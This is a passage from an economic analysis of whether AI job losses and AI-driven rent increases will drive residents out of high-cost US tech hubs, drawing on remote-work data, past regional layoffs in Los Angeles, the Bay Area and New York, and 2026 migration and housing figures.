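| Lifestyle | −4.2 | +4.0 |

Few movers gave remote work as a reason. About 12% said the pandemic had influenced them, and 17% of those who explained how mentioned remote work, which comes to about 2% of all moves. The true share is probably higher, because the company asked for an explanation only from people who said the pandemic had influenced them. Of those who mentioned remote work, 70% had household incomes above $100,000.

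Job loss came up almost as often, in 14% of the explanations. So some people did move after losing work, even in a slump that hit the whole country. However, the company's customers are a poor guide to what a 28-year-old programmer would do, because they were richer and older than most movers. More than half of those who gave their age were 55 or over.

### Living far from the employer

Employees lived an average of 15 miles from their employers in 2019 and 26 miles in 2024, according to payroll records from about 12,000 firms in *The New Geography of Labor Markets* (Akan, Barrero and colleagues, 2025). The share who lived more than 50 miles away rose from under 4% to nearly 10%, and among those who earned at least $200,000 it rose from about 8% to 20%.

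Many employees who live far from their employers may never have left an expensive city. By 2024, 12% of employees hired after March 2020 lived more than 50 miles from their employer, compared with 5% of those hired earlier. A San Francisco company that hires someone who has always lived in Ohio increases the average distance without anyone moving. Someone who goes into a San Francisco office once a week can also live 50 miles away and still commute.

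Some employees moved and kept their jobs. Among those who earned at least $150,000, stayed with their employer and changed zip codes in 2020, housing in the new area cost 16% less on average. The shift toward cheaper areas was strongest in 2020 and 2021 and continued more slowly through 2024.

Distant employees are also more likely to leave when a firm shrinks. At firms that cut their workforce by 1% to 2% in a month, distant employees left at a rate 0.2 percentage points higher than nearby ones. At firms that shrank by 14% to 15%, the gap was 3.3 points. Akan and colleagues found much the same pattern after allowing for age, sex and time in the job. They can't tell layoffs from resignations, so distant employees may have left because they had more job offers from other firms.

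If AI leads a Seattle software company to cut 1,000 jobs, a few hundred of those workers might live elsewhere. Fewer than 1,000 Seattle residents would then lose their paychecks, and so would some people in towns whose local employers have little exposure to AI. But most firms in the payroll data are small, and the largest technology companies may have a smaller share of distant employees.

### Finding a remote job after a layoff

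A remote job with a company in Dallas would be an obvious solution for a displaced analyst who wants to stay in San Francisco. Such jobs can pay well. ADP Research's *Long-distance work and compensation* reports that people who switched to long-distance jobs got bigger raises than similar people who switched to local ones, even when the new employer was in a lower-paying area. But many of these people, unlike the displaced analyst, presumably had a job to fall back on.

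Competition for remote jobs is intense. In December 2023, they made up 10% of openings but drew 46% of applications, according to the Kenan Institute's *How Cities Get Top Talent*. That is nearly eight times as many applications per opening as other jobs received. In their model of the economy, Bick and colleagues assume that unemployed people who could work remotely get about one remote job offer for every nine local ones. They chose that ratio to match the long-run level of remote work.

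Remote jobs make migration less necessary when only one city has a slump. In the model, people who can work remotely become less likely to leave that city. Because they stay, rents fall less, and workers who have to commute lose more and leave in larger numbers. AI would weaken this protection for people who can work remotely if it reduced hiring for remote jobs across the country at the same time as hiring for local jobs.

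### Remote work in 2026

Office mandates have not ended remote work. Americans worked about 26% of paid days from home in July 2026, according to WFH Research (2026), a group of economists who run a monthly survey. The share was the same in 2025, up from 7% in 2019. Flex Index's *Mandates vs Reality*, which uses federal data, reports that 34.9% of workers did some work at home in 2025, up from 33.4% in 2024, even as large employers called staff back.

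These totals don't show the effect of the mandates, because remote work might have grown faster without them. A mandate can also greatly affect one household while barely changing the national figure. If the invented analyst had moved to Columbus and the employer then ordered a return, going back would leave about $102,000 a year after rent and the cost of a second move, while a local job in Columbus would leave at most $80,000. The analyst would probably return, so strict mandates could bring some people back to expensive cities.

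Remote work lets few people live anywhere they like. In February 2026, about 12% of full-time employees worked entirely from home, according to FRED's *All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). About 65% worked entirely on site, according to another FRED series. The remaining 24% or so split their time, and most of them need to live within reach of an office.

### If AI takes remote jobs first

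The jobs people can do from home are often jobs that AI can do much of. A fully remote programmer receives instructions, writes code and sends it back through a computer, and an AI agent can do the same. Akan and colleagues' figures show that distant employees are concentrated in the industries that employ many programmers and analysts:

| Industry | Employees who lived more than 50 miles from work in 2024 |
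|---|---|
| Information, including software | 30% |
| Professional and business services | 20% |
| Finance and insurance | 16% |
| Health care, retail and manufacturing | 6–7% |
| Construction | 5% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 3% |

Remote jobs and jobs exposed to AI only partly overlap. A medical secretary who greets patients works on site but has high AI exposure, while a sales director who works from home may depend on relationships that AI can't easily replace.

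Neither Akan and colleagues nor Bick and colleagues test whether AI eliminates remote jobs before others. A good test would follow remote and on-site workers in the same occupation and compare how many lost their jobs after their employers adopted AI. The national figures are too noisy to settle the question. If AI eliminated a tenth of fully remote jobs and no others, the share of employees who are fully remote would fall by about one percentage point. FRED's figure for that share fell from 13.3% in March 2026 to 10.2% in April, then rose to 11.1% in May.

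Bick and colleagues assume that remote and on-site jobs end equally often. Even so, some remote workers in their model stay in expensive cities because, if they moved to a cheaper city and lost their job, they would have to look for work where local employers pay less. If AI eliminated remote jobs before on-site ones, more people would have that reason to stay, and fewer would move to cheap cities while they still had work.

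Suppose that after losing the job, the invented analyst would be employed 70% of the time in San Francisco or 80% of the time in Columbus, at local pay. Moving to Columbus for five years with a $150,000 remote job would then pay off only if the job lasts at least 22 months. An analyst who expects AI to take over the job within a year should stay in San Francisco.

### Had the people most willing to leave already gone?

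Remote work let many well-paid people leave expensive cities and keep their salaries. Those who wanted to leave and could do so had good reason to go in 2020 or 2021, so the people who stayed may like the city more or have stronger ties to it than those who left. If so, AI layoffs would cause fewer departures than they would have in 2019.

The slowdown in departures fits this idea. The New York area's net loss of residents to the rest of the country fell from about 290,000 in 2021 to 134,000 in 2023, according to the Kenan Institute, and Los Angeles's net loss fell from about 187,000 to 104,000. But the end of the pandemic and higher mortgage rates would also have slowed departures.

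In Bick and colleagues' model, the most expensive cities eventually lose 17% of the residents who could work remotely. Their total population falls by less than 2%, because lower rents attract people who have to commute. Only about half of the long-run change in population happens in the first few years, so by this estimate many people who would like to leave are still there. Some of them are waiting for a remote job and may never leave if AI eliminates those jobs.

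Newcomers have also replaced some of the people who left, and people who moved to a city recently tend to be more willing to move again. So the pandemic probably reduced the number of fully remote workers who were eager to leave, but it probably didn't remove most of the people who might leave after a layoff.

Hybrid workers are the clearest example of people who may still want to leave. Someone who had to be in a San Francisco office every Tuesday and Thursday could move to a distant suburb in 2021 but not to Columbus. A layoff would end both the office days that kept the worker nearby and the salary that made San Francisco affordable.

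## What happened when expensive cities lost well-paid jobs before?

California began to lose residents to other states after the aerospace cuts of the early 1990s, and the Bay Area lost them much faster after the dot-com crash than before it. New York lost fewer residents than before during the finance layoffs of 2008 and 2009, when a national recession left few better places to go. These figures count everyone who moved, not just laid-off workers.

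### Los Angeles after the Cold War

When the Cold War ended, the federal government bought fewer weapons, and the companies around Los Angeles that built missiles and military aircraft cut jobs. The region lost 127,000 aerospace jobs, 45% of the total, between 1988 and 1994 (Powers and Markusen, *A Just Transition?*, 1999). In December 1991, the industry still employed 226,300 people in Los Angeles County, about one worker in twenty, according to Economic Roundtable, a local research group. By early 1993, the county had lost about 80,000 aerospace jobs, roughly 2% of all its jobs.

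Paul Ong and Janette Lawrence of UCLA used unemployment insurance and employment records to find out what happened to people who lost aerospace jobs in 1989. Los Angeles Times' *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry* gives their results two years later:

| Situation two years after the layoff | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Jobless, or gone from California | half |
| In a new job that paid 33% less on average | about a third |
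| In a new aerospace job at close to the old wage | 17% |

The records cover only California employers, so an engineer who took a job in Arizona looks the same as one who was still unemployed in Burbank. At most half of these workers had left the state, and the true share was probably much lower.

Skills gave little protection. In a later group, 41% of engineers were out of work for at least 27 weeks. *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers* (Thomas and Ong, 2002) also found that displaced aerospace engineers were unemployed for a long time and earned less afterward. But *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers*, a study of California records, found that displaced aerospace workers fared about as well as people who had lost jobs in other durable-goods industries. *Wage Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s*, a RAND study by Schoeni and Dardia, followed 833,004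 California workers from 1989 to 1994 and found wage losses similar to those in other regions and periods.

Engineers who wanted to stay in defense had few places to go, because private defense employment fell by 40% nationwide between 1987 and 1996. Some of the work did move. Hughes Aircraft, for example, planned to close a missile-design plant with 1,900 workers in Los Angeles and move the operation to Tucson. Jobs outside defense were easier to find in neighboring states, where the economy was growing.

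### Why people left California

California had gained residents from other states for decades. Tax records used in *The Demise of California Reconsidered* (Gabriel, Mattey and Wascher, 1995) show a net gain of about 100,000 people in the year to mid-1988, but a net loss of about 170,000 in 1992–93. Census estimates in the San Francisco Fed's *The Slowing Exodus from California* (1996) put the peak loss at about 425,000 in 1993–94, or roughly 14 of every 1,000 residents. The tax records give lower figures partly because they cover only about 77% of Californians.

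To find out why people left, Gabriel and colleagues modeled migration between all 50 states from 1981 to 1992. For a move from state A to state B, their equation is

> ln(share of A's residents who move to B ÷ share who stay) = −0.053 × unemployment gap + 0.346 × wage gap + 0.009 × house price gap + other factors

Each gap is the figure for B minus the figure for A. Unemployment is in percentage points, and wages and house prices are relative to the national average. The other factors are distance, the ages of A's residents, and a fixed term for how much each state tends to attract or lose people. The house price effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

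In this model, a modest unemployment gap can cause a large net loss of residents. Suppose, using invented flows, that 600,000 people leave a state each year and 600,000 arrive. Unemployment there then rises by 2.5 percentage points relative to other states, about the size of California's gap in 1993 and 1994. The equation implies that departures rise by 14%, to 685,000, and arrivals fall by 12%, to 526,000. The state now loses a net 159,000 people a year, although 600,000 of the 685,000 who leave would have left anyway. Nearly half the net loss comes from the drop in arrivals. The model assumes that conditions in A and B matter equally, so this split isn't evidence of whether departures or arrivals changed more in California.

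The three economists estimated that California lost 258,000 people to other states in 1994–95. They attributed about 70% of this loss to unusually poor economic conditions compared with other states. Changes in unemployment mattered far more than changes in wages or house prices. A decline in quality of life, such as worse congestion or more fear of crime and earthquakes, explained at most about 20% of the earlier swing from a net gain to a net loss.

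Housing costs may still have mattered. The average California home sold for $211,500 between 1989 and 1992, compared with $133,200 nationally, but homes there had been expensive throughout the period, and the model's fixed term for each state absorbs lasting differences like this. The results therefore show that rising prices did not start the exodus, but they don't show whether laid-off workers would have been as ready to leave a cheaper state. Gabriel and colleagues also point out that congestion and similar problems may have driven employers away, in which case the model would count their effect as an effect of unemployment.

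The San Francisco Fed describes the people who left California as mainly young adults without a college degree, so most were probably not aerospace engineers. Newcomers from other states were better educated, so California lost only slightly more graduates than it gained. However, Gabriel and colleagues cite state tax returns showing that people who left between 1989 and 1992 earned more than the average Californian, which would fit job losses in a well-paid industry like aerospace.

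House prices in the Los Angeles area fell by roughly a quarter between 1990 and 1996. In mid-1996, California's unemployment rate was still about 1.75 percentage points above the national rate, and driver's license records suggest that the state was still losing about 275,000 people a year to other states.

### The Bay Area after the dot-com crash

Silicon Valley's technology companies added about 172,000 jobs between 1995 and 2000 and then lost most of them. Mann and Luo (2010), in *Crash and reboot*, found that high-tech employment in San Jose, San Francisco and the surrounding counties fell by 140,400, or 25.8%, between 2000 and 2004. In Santa Clara County (San Jose), unemployment rose from 2.4% to 7.0% in one year.

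Technology's share of all local jobs fell from 17.2% to 14.4%. These figures imply that the region lost about 360,000 jobs, or 11% of its employment, and that technology accounted for about 4 of those 11 percentage points. Most of the lost jobs were therefore in other industries. Some employers benefited from the layoffs, however. Bai, Li and Ma found in *Thy Bust, My Boom* that non-tech firms, especially small ones, grew in regions with tech layoffs, and that some hired the displaced workers.

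Makers of chips and computers also cut many jobs during the crash, partly because of foreign competition. The crash therefore overlapped with the China shock and is not a pure case of lost office work.

People left in large numbers. The Bay Area's net loss to the rest of the country rose from 5.5 people per 1,000 residents a year in the 1990s to 14.7 after the crash, according to *Bay Area* (2006), a news report. In Boston, another technology hub, the rate nearly doubled, to 9.5. Santa Clara County lost a net 201,499 people between 2000 and 2005, or 12% of its population, according to Demographia's *Net Domestic Migration*. But county figures include people who moved to a cheaper part of the same region. An expert quoted by the Population Reference Bureau says people in large metros were then moving to counties 40 or more miles away.

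Matloff (2004), in *finally, a truthful report out of Silicon Valley*, reproduces a San Jose Mercury News article on a study of one million workers by the Sphere Institute, a California research group. Half the Californians who worked in technology in 2000 had left the field by 2003. Nearly a quarter of the 2000 group had other kinds of jobs, often with pay cuts of 10% to 30%. Another 28% no longer appeared in California's job records because they had moved away, were self-employed or were out of work. As in the aerospace study, this figure is an upper limit on the share who left the state, and some of those who left would have gone without a crash.

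*Essays on Local Labor Markets* (Jin 2026) provides the best evidence that the crash itself made skilled workers move. College graduates in places where unemployment rose more after the crash were more likely to move away, and they went to cheaper places with lower pay. These effects were mostly among technology workers. For several years, graduates in the harder-hit places were also less likely to have a job, though their employment eventually recovered.

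Technology workers could look for similar jobs in the rest of the country, where high-tech employment fell by half as much (13%) and average pay hardly changed. But they also had professional reasons to stay. Jin and Heidi Artigue studied about 20,500 graduates who lost jobs in mass layoffs or closures in the 2010s. They found that having 10% more people from the same college in a city raised the odds of staying by about 4%, largely because those connections helped graduates find work. The Mercury News article describes a software designer who kept working through the crash because former colleagues kept hiring him.

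Changes in housing costs made it easier for laid-off renters to stay and for owners to leave. Rents in Silicon Valley fell by more than a quarter from their 2001 peak. House prices dipped only briefly and then rose well above their earlier level as mortgage rates fell, so an owner could sell for a high price and buy a home in a cheaper region with much less debt.

Between 2005 and 2009, about 400,000 people a year left the Bay Area and 345,000 arrived from elsewhere in the country, according to *Bay Area's Population Problem* (Dawid 2012). The net loss was roughly 8 per 1,000 residents, well below the rate after the crash. Jobs recovered only partly, and high-tech employment in 2008 was still 19.9% below its 2000 level. Companies had learned to manage with fewer workers, and many that grew did so in cheaper parts of the country.

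### New York after the financial crisis

Lehman Brothers, one of the largest investment banks in New York, failed in September 2008. Over the next two years, the city's securities firms cut roughly one in seven of their jobs. The lost jobs made up less than 1% of the city's employment, and the federal rescue of the banks prevented larger losses.

New York had been losing residents to the rest of the country long before the crisis. Brooklyn and Queens lost a net 110,000 people a year between 2000 and 2004, according to the Population Reference Bureau, though some moved only to the suburbs. During the recession, the metro area's net loss to the rest of the country shrank, the opposite of what happened in California in the 1990s.

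People can still move to places with more work during a national recession. *Regional labor market adjustment in the United States* (Dao, Furceri and Loungani, 2016) found that net migration responds more strongly to differences between regions during recessions than in normal times, although the response has weakened since the early 1990s. But few places were doing much better than New York. Unemployment peaked at about 10% in both the city and the country. Because the gap was so small, the model of Gabriel and colleagues would predict few additional departures.

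The housing collapse had also hurt some of the places New Yorkers usually moved to. Florida and Arizona had attracted people from expensive cities for years, but construction work there had become scarce. Finance workers had little chance of finding a similar job in another city, because banks were cutting staff in Charlotte, Chicago and London too.

House prices in the New York area fell by roughly a quarter between 2006 and 2012. The city's total employment recovered much faster than in either California case and was back above its 2008 level by 2012, though the securities firms were still smaller than before.

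### Comparing the three cities

| | Los Angeles, 1990s | Bay Area, 2000s | New York, 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled jobs lost | 45% of aerospace jobs | 26% of high-tech jobs | roughly 15% of securities jobs |
| Those losses as a share of all local jobs | about 2% by early 1993 | about 4% | under 1% |
| Net domestic migration before | California gained up to 100,000 a year | −5.5 per 1,000 a year | already a large loss |
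| During | California lost up to 425,000 a year (−14 per 1,000) | −14.7 per 1,000 a year | a smaller loss |
| After | California lost 275,000 in 1995–96 | about −8 per 1,000 a year | a larger loss again in the 2010s |
| House prices | fell by about a quarter | dipped, then rose | fell by about a quarter |
| Recovery | state unemployment still high after six years | high-tech jobs still 20% lower after eight years | total jobs back within four years |
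| Same work elsewhere | scarce | available, but reduced | scarce |
| Other work elsewhere | plentiful in nearby states | fairly plentiful | scarce |

The first two cases suggest that job loss caused more of the increase in departures than housing costs did. If 5.5 Bay Area residents per 1,000 would have left each year without the crash, the crash accounts for the other 9.2 per 1,000, or about 63% of the total. This estimate is rough because homes were more expensive by 2004 than in the 1990s, so more people might have left even without the crash.

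The timing of departures within California also suggests that people left because of job losses. The demographer Hans Johnson told the Los Angeles Times in *California Is Seen in Rearview Mirror* that most of the people who left in the early 1990s came from Los Angeles, and that many of those who left after the dot-com crash came from the Bay Area. Both regions had expensive housing and the same state taxes throughout, but each lost the most people when it was losing jobs.

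Housing costs can also drive people out when jobs are plentiful. California lost a net 225,800 people to other states in 2006, when house prices were near their peak and the economy was still growing, according to Next 10, a California research group. The state's losses slowed during the recession that followed, as New York's did.

Arrivals from abroad made each outflow harder to see in population totals. They replaced only some of the people California lost in the early 1990s. In the Bay Area, about 71,000 people a year came from other countries between 2005 and 2009, more than the 55,000 the region lost to the rest of the United States. New York's population grew between 2000 and 2010 because of immigration and births.

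Three cases can't establish a general rate at which people leave when skilled jobs disappear. Santa Clara, San Francisco and San Mateo counties together lost about 366,000 people to the rest of the country between 2000 and 2005, or 2.6 for every high-tech job the region lost. But that figure includes families, people who lost other kinds of jobs and people who would have left anyway. A similar calculation for New York, using the change in its outflow, would give a negative number because its outflow fell.

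## Are people leaving the most exposed cities now?

There is little sign so far that people are leaving the most exposed cities. AI seems to have led employers to hire fewer young people, but it hasn't put large numbers of experienced workers out of work. By mid-2025, San Francisco had almost stopped losing people to the rest of the country, and its rents have since risen sharply, partly because AI companies pay so well. Most of the latest migration figures end in July 2025, so they can't show the effects of the layoffs and rent increases of 2026.

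### Has AI displaced enough people to matter?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, divided them into fifths, and tracked employment from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026:

| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
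| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All workers | +6% |

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment of their less exposed peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The three economists find no evidence of widespread displacement and attribute the gap among young workers mainly to fewer hires.

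They don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. But it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it has widened since July 2025, when it was 15%.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of reduced hiring. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the decline relative to other industries.

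The hiring rate had mostly recovered by early 2025, but only because these industries had fewer young workers. For example, an employer that has 100 young workers and hires 30 a year has a hiring rate of 30%. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 26 a year, the rate is still about 30%, but it hires four fewer people a year.

*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) uses a national household survey that covers all ages. Since late 2022, job finding has slowed more for unemployed people who came from highly AI-exposed jobs in industries that use a lot of AI than for other unemployed people. The risk of losing a job has changed about as much for workers in these jobs as for everyone else, and their unemployment rate is still lower than that of other workers.

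Ahn and Carollo estimate that AI has raised the long-run US unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, though the estimate is considerably uncertain. In a metro with a million workers, that would be about 2,000 people, too few to change migration much even if many of them left.

The studies disagree about who is struggling to find work. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) finds that young people's employment fell mainly because fewer of them went straight into a job from outside the workforce, as many graduates do. Slow job finding among the unemployed matters less in the paper's data. None of the four studies finds that layoffs are the main cause.

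### Why arrivals would fall first

As with industrial robots, arrivals should fall before departures rise, because a hiring slowdown keeps newcomers away without costing any current employee a job.

Suppose employers in Bayview, the invented office city, hire 10,000 people aged 22 to 25 each year, including 4,000 from other metros. If they hire a fifth fewer, 800 people who would have moved to Bayview don't come. Another 1,200 young people already in the city are not hired, and some of them may move back to their parents' homes in other states. Those who move would count as departures even though nobody had lost a job.

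Experienced workers might even leave less often. Ahn and Carollo found that workers with high AI exposure now change employers less often, and many long-distance moves follow a new job. Suppose Bayview normally has 30,000 arrivals and 35,000 departures a year, and weak hiring across the country reduces arrivals by 3,000 and departures by 2,000. The city's net loss grows from 5,000 to 6,000 even though 2,000 fewer people leave.

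AI should therefore affect migration first by leading fewer people in their twenties to move to the most exposed cities, which population totals for all ages would hardly show.

### San Francisco and Seattle

San Francisco and Seattle both rank near the top for AI exposure, but in 2026 their housing markets moved in opposite directions. The housing figures below are Redfin data for July 2026, reported by GeekWire, with changes from a year earlier. The population and migration figures cover the year to July 2025:

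| | San Francisco | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Median home price | $1.6 million | $809,479 |
| Change in price | +6% | −3.6% |
| Change in home sales | +8.5% | −9.1% |
| Change in homes for sale | −18.4% | +16.7% |
| Net domestic migration | about −100 (city) | −9,070 (King County) |
| Change in population | +0.6% (city) | +1.2% (King County) |

Rents in San Francisco have risen much faster than the home prices Redfin reports. The median rent rose 25.6% in a year, according to the San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package With Immediate Actions*. In June 2026, 2.2% of the city's apartments were vacant and available, compared with 3.4% in New York and 4.1% in San Jose. On September 10, Mayor Daniel Lurie called this a "rent emergency" and announced six proposed ordinances and more than $30 million in spending to protect tenants. Eviction notices had risen 44%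 in a year, according to Mission Local (2026).

Estimates of the rise in home prices vary. Redfin (2026) reported an annual increase for the metro of 14.4% in March, compared with 6% in July. Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026) cites the brokerage Compass's estimate of 25% for the city alone. The market for expensive homes is the strongest. Angelo (2026) reports in *AI is quietly splitting the housing market in two* that prices of Bay Area luxury homes rose 13% while prices of cheaper homes fell.

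Highly paid AI workers are a major cause of these increases, but not the only one. San Francisco authorized fewer new homes in 2024 than in any year since 2010, and technology companies have called many employees back to the office. Rents were also recovering from a pandemic slump.

San Francisco's unemployment rate was 4.1% in January 2026, compared with 5.5% in Los Angeles County, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why L.A. is struggling while San Francisco is beginning to boom again* (2026). But not every technology worker in San Francisco is necessarily doing well despite the boom. The demographer Hans Johnson told the newspaper that other parts of the industry were weaker than AI.

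In Seattle, signed contracts to buy homes fell 15.6% in the year to July, the largest drop of any major metro, according to *Tech layoffs hit Seattle housing market* (Schlosser, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller employers have cut jobs or left workers worried about cuts. Some may be cutting jobs to help pay for AI infrastructure, not because AI does the work. Washington State's higher taxes on top earners and high home prices have also weakened demand.

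Layoffs can make it harder for homeowners to leave. The median Seattle home sold for about $30,000 less in July than a year earlier, and sellers outnumbered buyers by 65%. A laid-off engineer selling a house to move to Ohio might have to wait months or accept a low offer. Renters could leave when their lease ended.

Fewer people also seem to be moving to Seattle from San Francisco. Redfin's estimate of the net number of home shoppers looking to move from San Francisco to Seattle fell from more than 5,100 in the first quarter of 2021 to 369 in the first quarter of 2026. Shoppers don't always move, and with so much AI hiring in San Francisco, people there have less reason to leave. But one would also expect fewer people to move to a city when its employers stop hiring.

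The drop in arrivals goes back to 2021, well before the 2026 layoffs, so generative AI can't have started it. KNKX (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Seattle metro had a net loss of residents to other states for four years, and that fewer newcomers were arriving from California and elsewhere. Domestic arrivals in Washington State are about 18% below their pre-pandemic level, according to *Washingtonians are voting with the moving truck* by the Washington Policy Center, an advocacy group that argues people are leaving high-cost places.

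King County's net loss of 9,070 people is also small for a county of its size. The loss was 3.9 per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of 6.3 in US counties with at least a million people. These figures come from the Census Bureau's *Slow Growth Impacts Nation's Largest Counties Hardest* (2026) and, for King County's migration, from KIRO 7.

### Displaced from a job or priced out of a home

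AI can push people out of San Francisco by putting some workers out of a job and by making others rich enough to outbid their neighbors for homes. If more people leave the city in 2026, many of them may therefore still have jobs.

Alex Brenner, a 29-year-old who works in health care, told NPR about looking for an apartment in San Francisco with his fiancée. Other applicants bid up the rent on one by $500, then another $500, before the couple had seen it. They found a smaller place than they wanted, and he now has doubts about staying long term. If they left, they would count as two departures from one of the most AI-exposed cities in the country, though AI had not taken either of their jobs.

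The invented San Francisco analyst shows how the rent increase affects each group. A 25.6% increase raises the analyst's rent from $42,000 to about $52,800 a year. The table adds an invented health technician who pays the same rent and earns $90,000 in San Francisco or $70,000 in Columbus. As before, moving costs $6,000 a year for five years, and rent in Columbus is $20,000:

| Left each year after housing | San Francisco, old rent | San Francisco, new rent | Columbus |
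|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst with a secure job in either city | $108,000 | $97,200 | $74,000 |
| Laid-off analyst | $48,000 | $37,200 | $54,000 |
| Technician with a secure job in either city | $48,000 | $37,200 | $44,000 |

The employed analyst stays in either case. The laid-off analyst already had a reason to leave, and the higher rent makes it stronger. The technician moves only because of the rent.

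Rent control protects many San Francisco tenants from the full rent increase, but only while they stay in their current homes. David Blosser, who directs leasing at a local apartment agency, told NPR that teachers and service workers who need to move become "financially trapped in place".

Research on who left the Bay Area in the past fits the idea that people were priced out. Fischer and White (2026), in *Priced Out of the Bay*, used credit records to compare people who moved away between 2014 and 2025 with neighbors who stayed:

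| | Left the Bay Area | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 41 | 48 |
| Owned a home | 25% | 37% |
| Student debt | $10,827 | $4,618 |
| Credit score | 692 | 715 |

The people who left came from fairly typical neighborhoods, so they were not mainly the region's poorest residents. Those who left California between 2015 and 2019 moved to areas where rents were 38% lower and typical incomes were 23% lower. Five years later, their homeownership rate had risen by 9 percentage points. Fischer and White suggest that many wanted to buy a home and could only afford one elsewhere.

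The study can't show how many people left because they had lost a job. It measures income by neighborhood, so it can't distinguish a laid-off programmer from an employed teacher who lived on the same street. The figures on where people went also predate the AI boom.

San Francisco's population might not fall even if many people are priced out, because people with higher incomes would take their homes. Fischer and White found that more people have moved to the city than left it since mid-2024, after steep losses in the pandemic. Census estimates show a net domestic loss of only about 100 people in the year to July 2025. Neither figure measures how many lower-paid residents were replaced by AI employees.

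### The latest figures for six exposed metros

No single source gives a current count of arrivals and departures for all the expensive hubs, so the best available figures measure different things:

| Metro | What the latest figures show | Period |
|---|---|---|
| San Jose | Santa Clara County's population grew 0.3%, as foreign workers helped offset losses to other states | Year to July 2025 |
| San Francisco | The city's net domestic loss was about 100; the whole metro had lost 36,367 in an earlier year | Year to July 2025; 2022–23 |
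| Seattle | King County lost 9,070 people to the rest of the country and Snohomish County lost 525, while Pierce County gained some | Year to July 2025 |
| New York | The metro's population grew by 32,361, down from 291,111 the year before | Year to July 2025 |
| Boston | The metro's population growth fell by at least 70% | Year to July 2025 |
| Washington | The metro's population grew by 50,206, and net immigration fell 44% | Year to July 2025 |

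These figures for New York and Boston come from Brookings' *An immigration slowdown led to widespread declines in population growth* (2026), and the Daily Herald reported the drop in immigration to the Washington area. The closest figure for domestic migration from Boston covers all of Massachusetts, which lost about 182,000 people to other states over five years, according to a Pioneer Institute analysis that Fox News reported.

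Nearly all of these figures are more than a year old. The Census Bureau published its July 2025 metro estimates in March 2026. On the same schedule, the first estimates to include San Francisco's rent surge would appear in spring 2027. Tax records take even longer. Shilo's *San Francisco-Oakland-Fremont migration, mapped* gives the metro's 2025 population, but its IRS migration figures stop at 2022–23.

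The San Francisco metro's net loss of people to migration had already fallen from 97,457 in 2020–21 to 36,367 in 2022–23, according to IRS figures, though a change in method makes the comparison less exact. That year, 24,523 people moved to San Francisco from the San Jose metro and 17,983 moved the other way. San Jose therefore had a net loss of about 6,500 people to a metro that is also highly exposed.

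State figures are more recent than the tax records, but they also cover cheaper places. California gained 126,000 people from abroad in the year to July 2025 but had a net loss of 89,000 from all migration, according to the California Department of Finance's *E-6. Population Estimates and Components of Change by County*. That implies a net loss of about 215,000 people to other states.

Immigration policy explains most of the recent slowdown in population growth. Net immigration to the United States fell from 2.7 million in 2024 to 1.3 million in 2025, and the Census Bureau's *New Population Estimates Show Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) projects that it will fall to about 321,000 in 2026. Immigration fell by at least 30% in all 56 metros with more than a million people. In New York, it fell by 238,529, which accounts for about 92% of the slowdown in the metro's growth.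 Brookings found that the drop in immigration accounts for the whole slowdown in San Francisco.

San Jose and Seattle are especially vulnerable to tighter immigration rules because their technology companies hire many people from abroad. If fewer foreign programmers arrive, population estimates can't show whether the cause is visa restrictions, a lack of job offers or both.

Counties with at least a million residents lost a net 6.27 people per 1,000 to the rest of the country in the year to July 2024, and the rate was the same a year later. Kolko, in *With Less Immigration, Urban Growth Slowed in 2025*, reports that losses from New York and San Francisco have eased since the pandemic, and attributes the continuing movement out of urban counties mainly to housing costs. If AI job losses were driving people out, the rate for large counties should have risen, though the effect might be too small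 to notice in such broad figures or might have begun after July 2025.

Two other forces make the data hard to interpret:

- **Federal job cuts.** Brookings suggests that cuts to the federal workforce may have led more people to leave the District of Columbia. These workers lost well-paid office jobs in an expensive, highly exposed city, so someone looking only at the totals could easily blame AI.
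- **Interest rates.** High mortgage rates discourage many owners from moving, but not the richest AI employees. Veiga (2026), in *AI boom heats up Bay Area housing market*, reports that wealthy buyers often pay cash or make large down payments from sales of stock.

None of these figures shows whether people who lost jobs to AI moved away. The four employment studies measure jobs and hiring, and the population estimates don't record why anyone left. A convincing study would follow workers from before their employers adopted AI, as Autor and colleagues followed factory workers, and compare how often people in more and less exposed jobs moved away. It would also have to separate people who left because they lost their jobs from people who left because neighbors working at AI companies had pushed up rents.

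### What if AI investment falls?

San Francisco's recovery depends heavily on investors. AI companies have brought tens of billions of dollars of venture capital to the city, and part of the housing boom in 2026 came from employees selling shares or expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to go public. If investors became less willing to fund AI, those companies would probably slow hiring first and lay off workers later. Rents would level off or fall.

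A collapse in AI funding would be much more like the dot-com crash, when the Bay Area's net loss of residents to the rest of the country more than doubled, than like AI replacing workers everywhere. It would hit San Francisco hard but might do little direct harm to employers in Columbus, so displaced workers would have somewhere better to go.

A crash could reverse who leaves in the invented example of the analyst and the technician. Suppose rents in San Francisco fall back to $42,000 and the laid-off analyst can expect to work only 45% of the time there, down from 60%. The analyst would have $25,500 a year left after rent in San Francisco and $54,000 in Columbus. Moving would therefore be worth $28,500 a year, compared with $16,800 during the boom, despite the lower San Francisco rent. The technician would again have $48,000 and could afford to stay, provided the hospital kept its staff.

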